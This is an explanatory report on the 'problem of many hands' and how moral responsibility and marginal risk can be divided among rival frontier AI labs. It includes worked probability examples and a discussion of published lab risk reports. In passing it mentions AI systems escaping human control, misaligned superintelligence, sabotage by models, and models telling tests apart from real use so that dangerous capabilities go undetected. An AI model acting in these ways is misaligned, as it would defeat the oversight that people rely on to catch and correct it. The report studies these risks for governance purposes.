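# The Problem of Many Hands and Moral Responsibility for Aggregate Harms from AI Development

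## What the problem of many hands is and how AI development raises it

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many agents produced together. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980 while writing about government, and philosophers have since found it in engineering, computing and climate change. AI development raises the problem because some of the harm people expect from AI would be aggregate harm, meaning harm or risk of harm that results from the combined acts of several agents. A few companies, called frontier labs or simply labs in this report, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They buy chips from the same suppliers, learn from one another's results and time their releases partly in response to rivals. If the result is a disaster, or a more dangerous world than any of them would have chosen alone,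 each lab can point to the others, and it is not obvious what is wrong with that answer.

### From government offices to software

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, began with the fact that many officials in modern states contribute in many ways to a decision, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility for the result to any one of them. People commonly responded by assigning responsibility either to the person at the top of the hierarchy or to the organisation as a whole, and Thompson thought that both responses distort what responsibility is. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson observed that a leader who "takes responsibility" for a failure typically suffers little for it, and the ritual often cuts short the search for anyone else responsible. Blaming only the organisation makes every member equally guilty or equally excused,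 whatever each of them did.

Thompson preferred to assess responsibility one person at a time, and Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) gives a two-part test. An individual is responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions are a cause of it, and insofar as they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Each part has its own excuses ("someone else would have done it", "I didn't know", "I had no choice"), and much of the argument is about which excuses are valid.

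The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), fearing that as software took over consequential tasks, more harm would occur for which nobody accepted responsibility. Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability, along with treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning programs while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the four levels at which the problem arises. Inside a company, no one person makes all the development decisions. Separate teams write separate modules, often on top of outsiders' code. The finished program depends on other programs. It also runs on hardware, so after an accident investigators may struggle to tell whether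 the code, the machine or the interaction between them failed.

In these accounts, the culprit is mostly hard to find. Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart built their 2015 book around the stronger claim that there may be no culprit at all. According to a review of the book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, they define the problem as occurring when one can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of the individuals responsible for it. On this view, the problem is a gap in how responsibility is distributed.

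Not every gap in responsibility is troubling. In an interview for Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, van de Poel remarked that when a football team loses, one might attribute the loss to the team and not to any player. A gap matters morally when there is some reason to want somebody to be responsible. Van de Poel's reasons were justice for victims, deterrence, and working out the rules that a community wants to live by, all of which would apply to a serious AI disaster.

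Better records help to find a hidden culprit, and Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through a chain of machine-learning components as a technical challenge that engineers can meet. But records don't help when all the facts are known and nobody did anything blameworthy.

### How the conditions for blame can fail for everyone

*Risk and Responsibility* (van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist, 2013) sets out five conditions that philosophers commonly require before blaming someone for an outcome. The agent must have the capacity to act responsibly, have contributed causally to the outcome, have done something wrong, have acted freely, and have known what would follow or been in a position to know. Philosophers disagree about whether these are strict conditions or only reasons that count towards blame. Ordinary adults meet the first condition, but each of the other four can fail for every person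 involved even when the outcome is plainly bad.

The standard test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the act. If five labs release models that can all write convincing fraudulent emails in any language, fraudsters who lost access to one model would use another. No single lab's release therefore counts as a cause under this test, even though the five together made the fraud cheap. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) has a simpler example, in which two factories pollute and the fish die. In some versions one factory could have saved the fish by acting otherwise, and in others either could. The difficult cases are those in which no agent could have prevented the outcome alone.

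People may fail to foresee a harm because each holds only part of the relevant knowledge. TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands*, a course page from van de Poel's university, gives the example of a new fire-resistant material. One person studies its atomic properties, a second designs firefighters' outfits with it, a third runs the fire brigade and hired the designer, and a fourth cleans the outfits. The material then turns out to cause cancer under certain conditions. The researcher could easily have known the chemistry but not how a fire brigade treats its clothing, while the cleaner knew the treatment but no chemistry. If they had pooled what they knew, they could have foreseen the danger. A group can therefore satisfy the knowledge condition when none of its members does, a point that Quartz quotes from the 2015 book. In AI development, one team might know what a model can do while another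 knows who will have access to it. Van de Poel and Sand point out that with new technologies, including AI, people may be unable to learn of some risks before they materialise, and pooling knowledge does not help in those cases.

Control is the condition that officials and executives most like to contest. An engineer may say that refusing a task would only pass it to a colleague, and a lab's chief executive may say that falling behind would end the company. The wrongdoing condition can go unmet in a less obvious way, because each act may be acceptable taken alone. In a tragedy of the commons, users exhaust a shared resource although each of them behaves rationally. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist cite the philosopher Johnson, who holds that no user has a duty to hold back until there is a collective agreement, so no individual deserves blame for exhausting the resource. Others reject this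 view. A lab could similarly argue that the risk from its own model would be tolerable if it were the only lab, and that it did not create the other labs.

Thompson thinks that people accept such excuses far too readily. If "someone else would have done it" excuses the first person, it also excuses the someone else, and so on until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore widens the causal test so that an act can count as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other acts sufficient for the same result. Describing the outcome more narrowly also helps. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but particular people did fail to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Executives can't plead ignorance of a particular crew's mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable when everyone had strong incentives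 to finish fast. And people who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they disliked their choices. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, and one can still ask what the realistic alternatives were.

Much of this carries over to AI, especially the remark about haste. But this only narrows the gap, because Thompson argues that even after investigators have found every individual fault, the harm may exceed all of them together. The philosopher David Storrs-Fox makes a similar point in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* about Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients. Many people made mistakes, but each person's blame may be rather small compared with the harm.

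It is less clear that this remainder must always belong to someone. Blame does not have to match the size of the harm. A driver who glances away for a second may kill a whole family and deserve only moderate blame for it. Storrs-Fox answers that the British state was a further culprit in the blood scandal, because it can act and bear blame as a group. Whether companies are agents of this kind is disputed. It is much less plausible that a set of rival companies is one, since they have no common management and make no shared decisions.

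### Blame, liability and duty

After Volkswagen's emissions cheating was exposed in 2015, its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned, accepting responsibility while denying wrongdoing. The two positions can be consistent, because someone can be responsible in one sense and not in another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of the word. A person may be a cause of an event, have duties that come with a role, be liable to a legal sanction, or be morally responsible.

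The main distinction for aggregate harm from AI is between backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility. Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame, or to a duty of repair, for something that has happened. It includes both blame and legal liability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes are often confused. Blame requires fault, but liability depends on the law, and a legislature may have good reasons to make a company pay for damage that was nobody's fault, for instance because the company can afford it and the victim cannot. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or reduce future harm, and a person or organization can have it without having done anything yet.

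The debate on climate change shows that the duty to remedy a harm can be separated from responsibility for causing it. Under the "polluter pays" principle, whoever caused the damage must put it right. Under the "ability to pay" principle, which van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist also discuss, those with the most resources should do the most, whatever they contributed to the damage. Applied to AI, the second principle could place the greatest duty to fund safety research on a rich lab with no record of causing harm.

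Surveys can blur the distinction between responsibility for addressing a risk and blame for the resulting harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible various actors are for addressing each of 24 risks. Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all of them, and governance actors such as regulators also scored high. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so the ratings are good evidence that experts expect developers to act, but poor evidence about whom to blame if they don't, or how to divide blame between a lab and the regulator who let it proceed.

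The two directions are still linked. Thompson's remedy for many hands is to appoint particular people to oversee an organisation's structure and change it where necessary, so that after the next failure it is clear who neglected a duty. They get the information for this from backward-looking inquiry. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and Thompson thinks this weakened its recommendations, because readers could not tell from them which offices had failed and needed redesigning.

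### The responsibility gap is a different problem

Writers on AI often mention the problem of many hands together with the "responsibility gap", a term coined by the philosopher Andreas Matthias in 2004. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products. Matthias argued that a learning machine may behave in ways its manufacturer could not foresee, and that society must then either forgo the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) treats the responsibility gap and the many-hands problem as two ways of thinking about the same difficulty. *Higher-Order Responsibility* uses "responsibility gap" differently, applying it to groups of any kind of agent without reference to unpredictable machines.

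Responsibility for a harm from AI can be hard to assign because the machine is unpredictable or because many people divided the work. To tell which, we can imagine that one person had written the code, trained the model, installed it and given the instructions. If that person would plainly have been to blame, the difficulty comes from the division of the work, but if even they could not have foreseen or controlled the harm, it comes from the machine's unpredictability.

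*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a case in which OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks through tools and plugins, sends a message containing confidential information to the wrong group of people. The fault may lie in the user's vague instruction, the agent's planning, the plugin that retrieved the information or the loose permissions that allowed the action. If one person had both written the instruction and set the permissions, that person would have little excuse, so those two faults fit the problem of many hands. The agent's planning is different because perhaps nobody could have predicted it.

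Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether collectives can be responsible, depending on how one conceives of AI agency. That may hold for many real systems, since they always have several makers. But the problem of many hands does not reduce to the responsibility gap, and this is what matters for aggregate harm. Labs can pressure one another into careless releases even if every model does exactly what its makers predicted.

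The problems can also occur together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers harm from the collective actions of many AI agents, for which no single agent may be fully responsible. Tracing an outcome to the actions that led to it is hard even within one agent, and harder across several.

### Whose hands

Inside a lab, the many hands belong to employees. Cooper and colleagues follow a model through the usual pipeline. Some people frame the task and choose the data, others choose a design, others run the training many times and select the version that scores best, and others monitor the model after release. A bias that enters with the data may grow at each later step without anyone having done something that looks like the cause.

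The labs themselves form the next level, followed by their suppliers and investors, who include chip makers, cloud companies, shareholders, and the makers of the components and tools that AI systems rely on. Suppliers and investors are easy to overlook, including in law. Many of the tools that AI agents use come from third parties, and according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), these third parties fall outside the main categories of the European Union's AI Act because they provide neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system. States form the outermost level. They regulate the labs, but they also contribute to AI development by buying from the labs, subsidising them and urging them to compete with foreign rivals.

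Deciding who is responsible at one level does not decide who is responsible at the next. If a court found that a lab bore a tenth of the responsibility for some harm, it would still have to ask who within the lab bore it. The upper levels also differ in kind from the cases that Thompson and Nissenbaum had in mind. Rival labs have no common superior and no licence or contract that ties them to each other, whereas officials in a ministry have a common superior, and the makers of a software component usually have at least a licence or contract with its users.

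Besides organised groups and people engaged in joint action, Van de Poel and his co-authors recognise "occasional collections". According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, these have no common aim but could reasonably be expected to organise to avoid harm or do good. If the labs fit that description, they can be collectively responsible for failing to organise, and the definition of many hands applies to them. If it is unreasonable to expect rivals to organise, there may be no responsible collective, and the bad outcome would not, strictly speaking, involve a responsibility gap.

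### Four ways in which harms add up

How one should judge a contribution depends partly on how it combines with others. Contributions can combine in at least four ways, and there are examples of each in AI. The figures below are invented to illustrate these patterns.

The simplest pattern is steady accumulation, in which the total harm is roughly the sum of the parts. Machine-written submissions to scientific journals are an example. Each lab's model adds some, and every submission takes up a little more of the referees' time. If one lab's model wrote a fifth of these submissions, and they stopped coming and nothing replaced them, the burden from machine-written submissions would fall by about a fifth.

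Some harms occur only when combined contributions cross a threshold. Suppose a regional power grid has 3 gigawatts to spare, five labs each build a data centre there that draws 1 gigawatt, and the grid fails. Four data centres would have been enough to overload it, so each lab can truthfully say that the grid would have failed even if that lab had not built its data centre. This is overdetermination, in which an outcome has more contributing causes than it needs. It can produce a responsibility void, in which a group brings about a bad outcome but no member is responsible for it.

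In a third pattern, several actors each independently risk causing the same kind of disaster. Suppose each of five labs runs a 2% risk that criminals steal its best model and use it to make a biological weapon. The chance that this happens at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵, or about 9.6%, although no lab took a risk of that size. If the disaster happens, it may not be a collective harm, because one particular lab lost the model. The problem of many hands therefore affects judgements beforehand about how much risk is acceptable more than judgements afterwards about who is responsible. The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If all five labs rely on the same flawed security software, one attack could defeat them all. The chance of at least one theft would then be lower than 9.6%, but several thefts at once would be much more likely.

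In the fourth pattern, each actor speeds up the others. Suppose one lab launches early, and its four rivals cut their safety testing from two months to two weeks to keep up. This raises the risk at each rival from 2% to 3%, while the first lab's own risk stays at 2%. The combined chance of disaster rises by about 3.6 percentage points, to 1 − 0.98 × 0.97⁴, or about 13.2%. That increase is larger than the entire risk from the first lab's own model, and all of it comes from other companies' products, so an accurate safety report on the first lab's model could miss it. The calculation doesn't determine how much of the increase the first lab is responsible for, given that its rivals chose to cut their testing.

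Real cases mix these patterns. A race between labs may raise each one's independent chance of an accident and also bring some threshold closer.

Climate change is the standard example of the problem of many hands, but it is a misleading guide to AI in one respect, the size of each contributor's share. Udo Pesch's *Responsibility in a complex world* (2020) puts average emissions at 4.4 tons of carbon dioxide per person. Across roughly eight billion people, that makes about 35 billion tons a year, and one person's share is too small to notice. The number of frontier labs depends on the definition, but it is closer to ten than to a thousand. If there were ten labs of equal size, each one's share would be a tenth.

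So a lab cannot easily argue, as a motorist can, that its contribution is too small to matter. Labs can also see and react to what their rivals do, which makes the fourth pattern far more important among labs than among motorists. The argument that nobody need hold back until there is an agreement also seems weaker for ten companies, whose leaders could meet in one room, than for eight billion strangers. But small numbers do not fully settle the question of blame, because a lab that makes up a tenth of the industry might still make very little difference by stopping if the other nine would hire its staff and serve its customers within the year.

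## How much of the total risk one lab adds

A lab that makes up a tenth of the industry may account for a tenth of the risk from AI or for almost none of it, depending on how one measures its share. Absolute risk is the total risk, while marginal risk is how much one agent's conduct changes that total relative to a stated baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and their probability is hard to estimate, but one can often tell that one model is more dangerous than another.

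A third measure, the Shapley share, is an agent's marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the agents could have joined. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among those who produced them, and it can divide a risk in the same way.

### The formulas

Suppose there are N labs, and call the set of all of them L. For any group of labs S, let v(S) be the chance of a disaster if only the labs in S existed. Then:

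- Absolute risk = v(L)
- Marginal risk of lab i = v(L) − v(L without i)
- Shapley share of lab i = the sum, over every group S that leaves out i, of [|S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! ÷ N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

|S| is the number of labs in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings of the labs in which exactly the labs in S come before lab i. The second bracket is the risk that lab i adds when it joins them.

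Suppose two labs release equally capable models, and criminals need only one of them to carry out an attack. Either model alone would raise the chance of an attack by 10 percentage points, and both together would also raise it by 10. Each lab's marginal risk is zero, because the other lab's model would still be available without it. A lab's Shapley share is the average of what it adds across the two possible orders of release. It adds 10 points if it releases first and nothing if it releases second, so its share is 5 points.

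Shapley shares always add up to the total, which makes them convenient for dividing credit or costs. Mulligan (2026), in *AI distribution and Shapley value*, uses them to separate what AI companies contribute to their models from what other people contribute, such as training data. But a lab's Shapley share doesn't measure how the total risk would change if the lab stopped. For a related reason, the philosopher Derek Parfit rejected shares as a way of judging acts.

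### Five labs with a small risk each

Five labs that each run an independent 2% risk of disaster have a combined risk of about 9.6%. For N labs with a risk p each, the total is 1 − (1 − p)^N. One lab's marginal risk is p × (1 − p)^(N − 1), the chance that this lab causes a disaster and no other lab does. Because the labs are all alike, each lab's Shapley share is the total divided by N.

If four labs each had a 2% risk instead of five, the total risk would be 7.76%, so the fifth lab adds 1.84 percentage points. Its Shapley share is 1.92 points. The two measures nearly agree because two labs are unlikely to both cause a disaster, so their risks overlap little. These figures, like those in the calculations that follow, are illustrations, not estimates for real labs.

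The presence of other reckless labs can be a very weak excuse for a lab's own recklessness. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a biology laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory then learns that another is just as careless. The post treats it as obvious that this doesn't make the first laboratory's conduct acceptable. The second laboratory also barely changes the first one's marginal risk, which falls only from 1% to 0.99% a month.

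### Three developers with a large risk each

The same author reasoned that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be three to ten times lower than the total. The author thought this difference was too small to turn an unacceptable chance of human extinction into an acceptable one. The rule of thumb is nearly right for the five labs at 2%, where the total is 5.2 times the marginal risk. A commenter replied with a case in which it fails badly.

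In the commenter's example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, and each has only a 10% chance of aligning it well enough that it doesn't kill everyone. The first superintelligence decides the outcome, because an aligned one would prevent later misaligned ones. The chance that at least one developer succeeds in building one is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so the chance that everyone is killed is 0.9 × 99.2%, or 89.28%. With two developers, it would be 0.9 × 96%, or 86.4%. The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, about one thirty-first of the total risk.

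The first developer to join adds 72 points of risk, the second adds 14.4 and the third adds 2.88. Each developer is equally likely to hold each place in the order, so each one's Shapley share is the average of the three, 29.76 points. That is about ten times what a developer adds by joining last.

Each of the three developers can truthfully say that the world would be only 2.88 points safer without it. But their marginal risks add up to only 8.64 of the 89.28 points, so about 80 points do not appear in any developer's figure. (For the five labs at 2%, the marginal risks add up to 9.2 of the 9.6 points.) The commenter agreed that such a calculation ignores the possibility of coordination. This is a large omission, because all three stopping together would remove the whole 89.28 points.

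The exact result depends on the assumption that the first superintelligence determines the outcome. If a later misaligned one could still kill everyone, the total risk would be 1 − 0.28³, or 97.8%, and the third developer would add 5.6 percentage points, still far less than a third of the total.

The author accepted the correction and added in a footnote that risks from several developers are partly overdetermined. Oddly, this means that the risk a lab adds shrinks as its rivals become more dangerous. If a lab's staff believe that other labs will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, they can conclude that their own work hardly matters, even though their lab is running the same risk as the others.

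### Correlated failures

These calculations treat the labs' failures as independent, but shared security software could make labs fail together. The footnote to *marginal risk is bs* gives a broader reason they might, which is that developers build AI with similar technology. If the main uncertainty is whether that technology is safe at all, the labs' outcomes are closer to a single coin flip than to several separate ones.

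In the extreme case, five labs that each have a 2% risk of failure would all fail together or not at all. The total risk would be 2%, removing any one lab would not reduce it, and each lab's Shapley share would be 0.4 percentage points.

It is more realistic to assume that the labs share some risks but not others. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the training method used by all five labs would cause a disaster at every one of them, and each lab also has a separate risk of about 1%, for an overall risk of about 2% per lab. The total risk is then about 5.9%. The fifth lab adds about 1 percentage point of that, roughly half of what it would add if its entire 2% risk were independent of the other labs.

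Correlation therefore weakens the case for leaving the industry, but it strengthens the case for safety research, because a lab that found the common flaw and published a fix would protect all five labs. In the mixed example, this would cut the total risk by about 0.95 points, almost exactly as much as closing the lab would. But the lab would have to find the flaw before it caused a disaster, and the other labs would have to adopt the fix.

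### When a lab changes its rivals' behaviour

A lab's marginal risk also includes the risk it creates by putting pressure on its rivals, as in the earlier example of the early launch. In the example of five labs with independent risks, if the fifth lab's entry makes the other four hurry and raises each one's risk from 2% to 2.5%, the total becomes 1 − 0.98 × 0.975⁴, or 11.4%. Without the fifth lab, the total would have been 7.76%, so the lab's net effect is about 3.7 points, twice its direct contribution.

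Suppose instead that the lab publishes safety methods that the other four adopt, lowering their risk to 1.5% each. The total is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.985⁴, or 7.75%, almost the same as if the fifth lab had never existed. The lab adds a 2% risk but removes half a point at each of its four rivals. To lower the total, it would have to reduce its rivals' risk by more than about a quarter.

The Shapley calculation instead divides the risk added by influence between the lab that applied the pressure and the labs that gave in to it. In the version where the rivals hurry, the fifth lab's share is about 2.9 points and each of the others has about 2.1. The total is 1.8 points higher than it would be without any influence, with about half of the increase assigned to the fifth lab and half to its rivals. This split comes from the symmetry of the formula and doesn't show that the division is fair, because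 the calculation includes no information about who threatened whom or whether the rivals had reasonable alternatives.

In the version where the rivals adopt better methods, the fifth lab's Shapley share is still about 1 point, even though removing the lab would change nothing. For a lab deciding whether to continue, the marginal figure is more relevant because it compares the outcomes the lab is choosing between. The Shapley share is more relevant to dividing a bill afterwards.

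### Choosing the baseline

In all these examples, the baseline is a world without the lab. In practice, companies mostly assess their models one at a time, against various baselines. Williams and colleagues list human performance on the same tasks, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Another option is a world with no AI.

The choice can change the answer a great deal. Suppose that the chance of a biological attack in the next ten years depends on the best model available to attackers, and that a lab's new model raises it to 2.5%. With invented figures for the alternatives, the same release looks like this:

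| Baseline | Chance of an attack at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 1.5 points |
| Last year's best models | 1.6% | 0.9 points |
| The lab's own previous model | 1.8% | 0.7 points |
| A rival's current model | 2.4% | 0.1 points |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. Comparing the lab's model with a world without AI gives the full effect of having a model this capable, while comparing it with a rival's model gives the change on the day of release. In terms of the order in which labs are counted, the no-AI baseline puts the lab first and the rival baseline puts it last.

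*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether the baseline includes existing AI models. The paper warns that if it does, every new model may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the risk could grow exponentially. For example, if each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the best model already available, twenty releases could multiply the risk by 6.7.

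Labs can also get round a limit on marginal risk per release. As *marginal risk is bs* points out, a lab can make each increase smaller by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. And if ten companies each add one point of risk a month, the total rises by ten points a month. A limit on how fast risk may grow would stop labs from avoiding it with smaller steps, but it would have to cover all the companies together to control the total.

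It is also often unclear whether the baseline includes a company's own existing systems or only its competitors', as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes. If it includes the company's own systems, the risk the company created last year no longer counts against it this year. The paper also asks whether companies should allow for models that competitors are expected to release, and warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so.

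A rival's model is a reasonable baseline when the two models are substitutes, as they roughly are for a criminal who knows about both and can easily switch. It is a poor baseline for accidents. Williams and colleagues point out that harmful health advice is likely to increase with the number of people using unsafe models, whichever company made them, and that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second could double that chance. Several labs nevertheless use a rival baseline in their competitor clauses, which make their safeguards depend on what rival labs do.

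Some risks would be zero without AI, so all of that risk counts as added. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguishes one such risk, an AI system going rogue, from cyberattacks, which people carried out long before AI.

### Attempts to estimate a real lab's effect

Nobody appears to have published a numerical estimate of one real lab's net effect on total risk. The existing numerical models estimate how much risk AI as a whole adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models scenarios such as phishing, ransomware and espionage, and compares the risk with no significant use of AI to the risk when all the attackers in the scenario make full use of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes a similar approach, relying on historical frequencies and expert judgement. To find one lab's part, a researcher would also have to estimate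 the risk with every AI model except that lab's, after attackers had switched to the alternatives.

Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, has come closest to assessing its own risk. Anthropic (2026) said its new series of risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives its conclusions in words rather than numbers. It rates the risk of sabotage by AI models as "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk of novel chemical or biological weapons as low with substantial uncertainty.

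The February report distinguishes marginal from absolute risk, but for novel weapons it gives both the same grade. In the example of five labs at 2%, the total risk is five times one lab's marginal risk, and a scale that can rate both "low" is too coarse to show the difference.

Anthropic also uses "absolute" in an unusual sense, to mean the risk that would exist across the industry if all developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. If a careful lab has a 0.5% risk and its four rivals have 3% each, the absolute risk by this definition is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%, while the risk the world actually faces is about 11.9%. The definition is useful for asking whether a lab's standards would be good enough if everyone followed them, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the actual situation is.

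Anthropic acknowledges in its February report that its models may help other developers build powerful systems sooner. Rivals may train their own models on Claude's outputs, for instance, or learn from leaks, and Anthropic's commercial success may attract more investment to the whole field. Anthropic also lists benefits, such as developing safety practices that other labs can copy. It concludes that its work so far passes a cost-benefit test for society, but it calls the acceleration effects "inherently difficult to quantify" and gives no figure for them or for the benefits. Those two effects moved the fifth lab's net contribution between 3.7 points and zero.

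It is not even clear whether speeding up AI development raises or lowers risk. Anthropic suggests that faster development could raise risk by leaving less time for research and regulation. It could also lower risk, for example by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. People who disagree about these political questions will disagree about whether the same lab makes the world safer, even if they agree about what its models can do.

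Even the direct risk from a lab's own models, which should be easier to assess, is disputed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. Anthropic published a second report in August. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, the second report raised the risk grade for misalignment to "low" because of increased uncertainty, and gave automated research the same grade. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident than before about an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

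According to thezvi, the August report's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from novel biological weapons ranged from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold difference. They cover the whole threat, so even precise estimates would not show how much of it to attribute to Anthropic.

### What stays out of reach

Better testing could narrow some of this uncertainty. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still don't systematically compare them with existing tools and models. A common baseline would also help, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers use different ones. But testing is becoming harder. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests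 from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Outsiders also know little about a lab's safeguards, because companies keep some of them confidential.

Testing a lab's models can't show what other labs would have done if that lab had never existed. Researchers can't rerun the last five years without one company, and there are too few frontier labs for a statistical comparison. In the five-lab example, a change of half a percentage point in each rival's risk was enough to double or cancel the fifth lab's effect. Nobody can currently measure a rival's risk that precisely, let alone determine how much of it another company caused.

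The calculation can still help test a lab's claims. If a lab in the fifth lab's position says its existence makes the world safer, it implies that it has cut its rivals' risk by more than a quarter. One can then ask which safeguards the rivals copied, whether they would have adopted them anyway, and how much testing they skipped to keep up.

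## Whether a small contribution to a collective harm can be wrong

Suppose somebody managed to measure a lab's marginal risk and found that it was tiny, or even zero. The lab might then argue that it had done nothing wrong. This is the inefficacy objection, the claim that a collective harm cannot make an act wrong if the harm would be no smaller without that act. Philosophers have mostly discussed it using examples of shoppers, voters and motorists, and some of their answers change when there are only a few contributors.

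### The bandits and the Sunday drive

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* gives a famous example. A hundred villagers are about to eat lunch, each with a plate of a hundred baked beans, when a hundred armed bandits arrive and each eats one villager's lunch. By the following week the bandits have developed scruples, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), although the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

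Glover thought that the bandits had done harm. Under his Principle of Divisibility, as explained in Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a contribution too small to notice counts as a fraction of the harm, not as zero. Each bandit took a hundredth of a lunch from each of a hundred people, which adds up to one lunch, the same as in the first raid.

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considered someone who drives a car that burns a lot of petrol on a sunny Sunday afternoon, just for fun. He could find no sound moral principle that forbids the drive. He argued that climate change will be just as bad without it, much as a river swollen by torrential rain will flood whether or not somebody upstream empties a bottle of water into it. He still held that governments have a duty to act on climate change.

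One difference between the cases is that the bandits rob people at gunpoint. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts that inefficacy doesn't excuse such conduct. Someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the injuries would have been the same without them. The objection is more plausible for acts that would be innocent if nobody else did them, like the Sunday drive. Building a data centre is usually such an act. But testing a dangerous product on people without telling them would be wrong even if only one lab did it, so a lab could not defend itself by pointing out that others did the same.

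The inefficacy objection also differs from the free-rider problem. In *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, Juvshik argues that AI development has this problem. A company that paused its experiments would bear the cost, while its rivals would share the benefit of safer AI, so the company has a selfish reason to continue. A lab that raises the inefficacy objection claims instead that its pause would benefit nobody.

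### Parfit's five mistakes

The most influential reply comes from Derek Parfit. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, devoted a chapter, "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", to errors that people make when they work out the effects of what they do:

- crediting each person with an equal share of what a group achieves
- looking only at the effects of single acts, and never at the effects of sets of acts
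- ignoring very small chances
- ignoring very small effects
- ignoring effects too small for anyone to perceive

On the "share-of-the-total" view, as Carter explains in *Dilemmas*, two friends who together save a hundred lives get credit for fifty each. Parfit tested this view on a mining accident. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people can raise the lift to free them by standing on a platform. One of the four could instead leave and save ten other people alone, and a fifth person is ready to step onto the platform. If the rescuer counts shares, staying saves 25 people and leaving saves ten, so the rescuer should stay. But then the ten die needlessly, because the miners would have been saved anyway.

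The view fails in the other direction if there is no fifth person and the rescuer could save fifty people elsewhere. Fifty is more than the rescuer's share of 25, so the rescuer should apparently leave, and a hundred miners die. The difference the rescuer makes is what matters in both versions, and it is zero lives in the first and a hundred in the second.

The differences that individuals make can add up to more than the total effect. In the second version, each of the four rescuers makes a difference of a hundred lives, although there are only a hundred miners. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a speaker who wins a debate by two judges' votes to one. The speaker and the two judges who voted for the speaker each made the difference. A lab that is one of five partners in a safety project should therefore ask what the project would lose without it,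 and not claim a fifth of the achievement.

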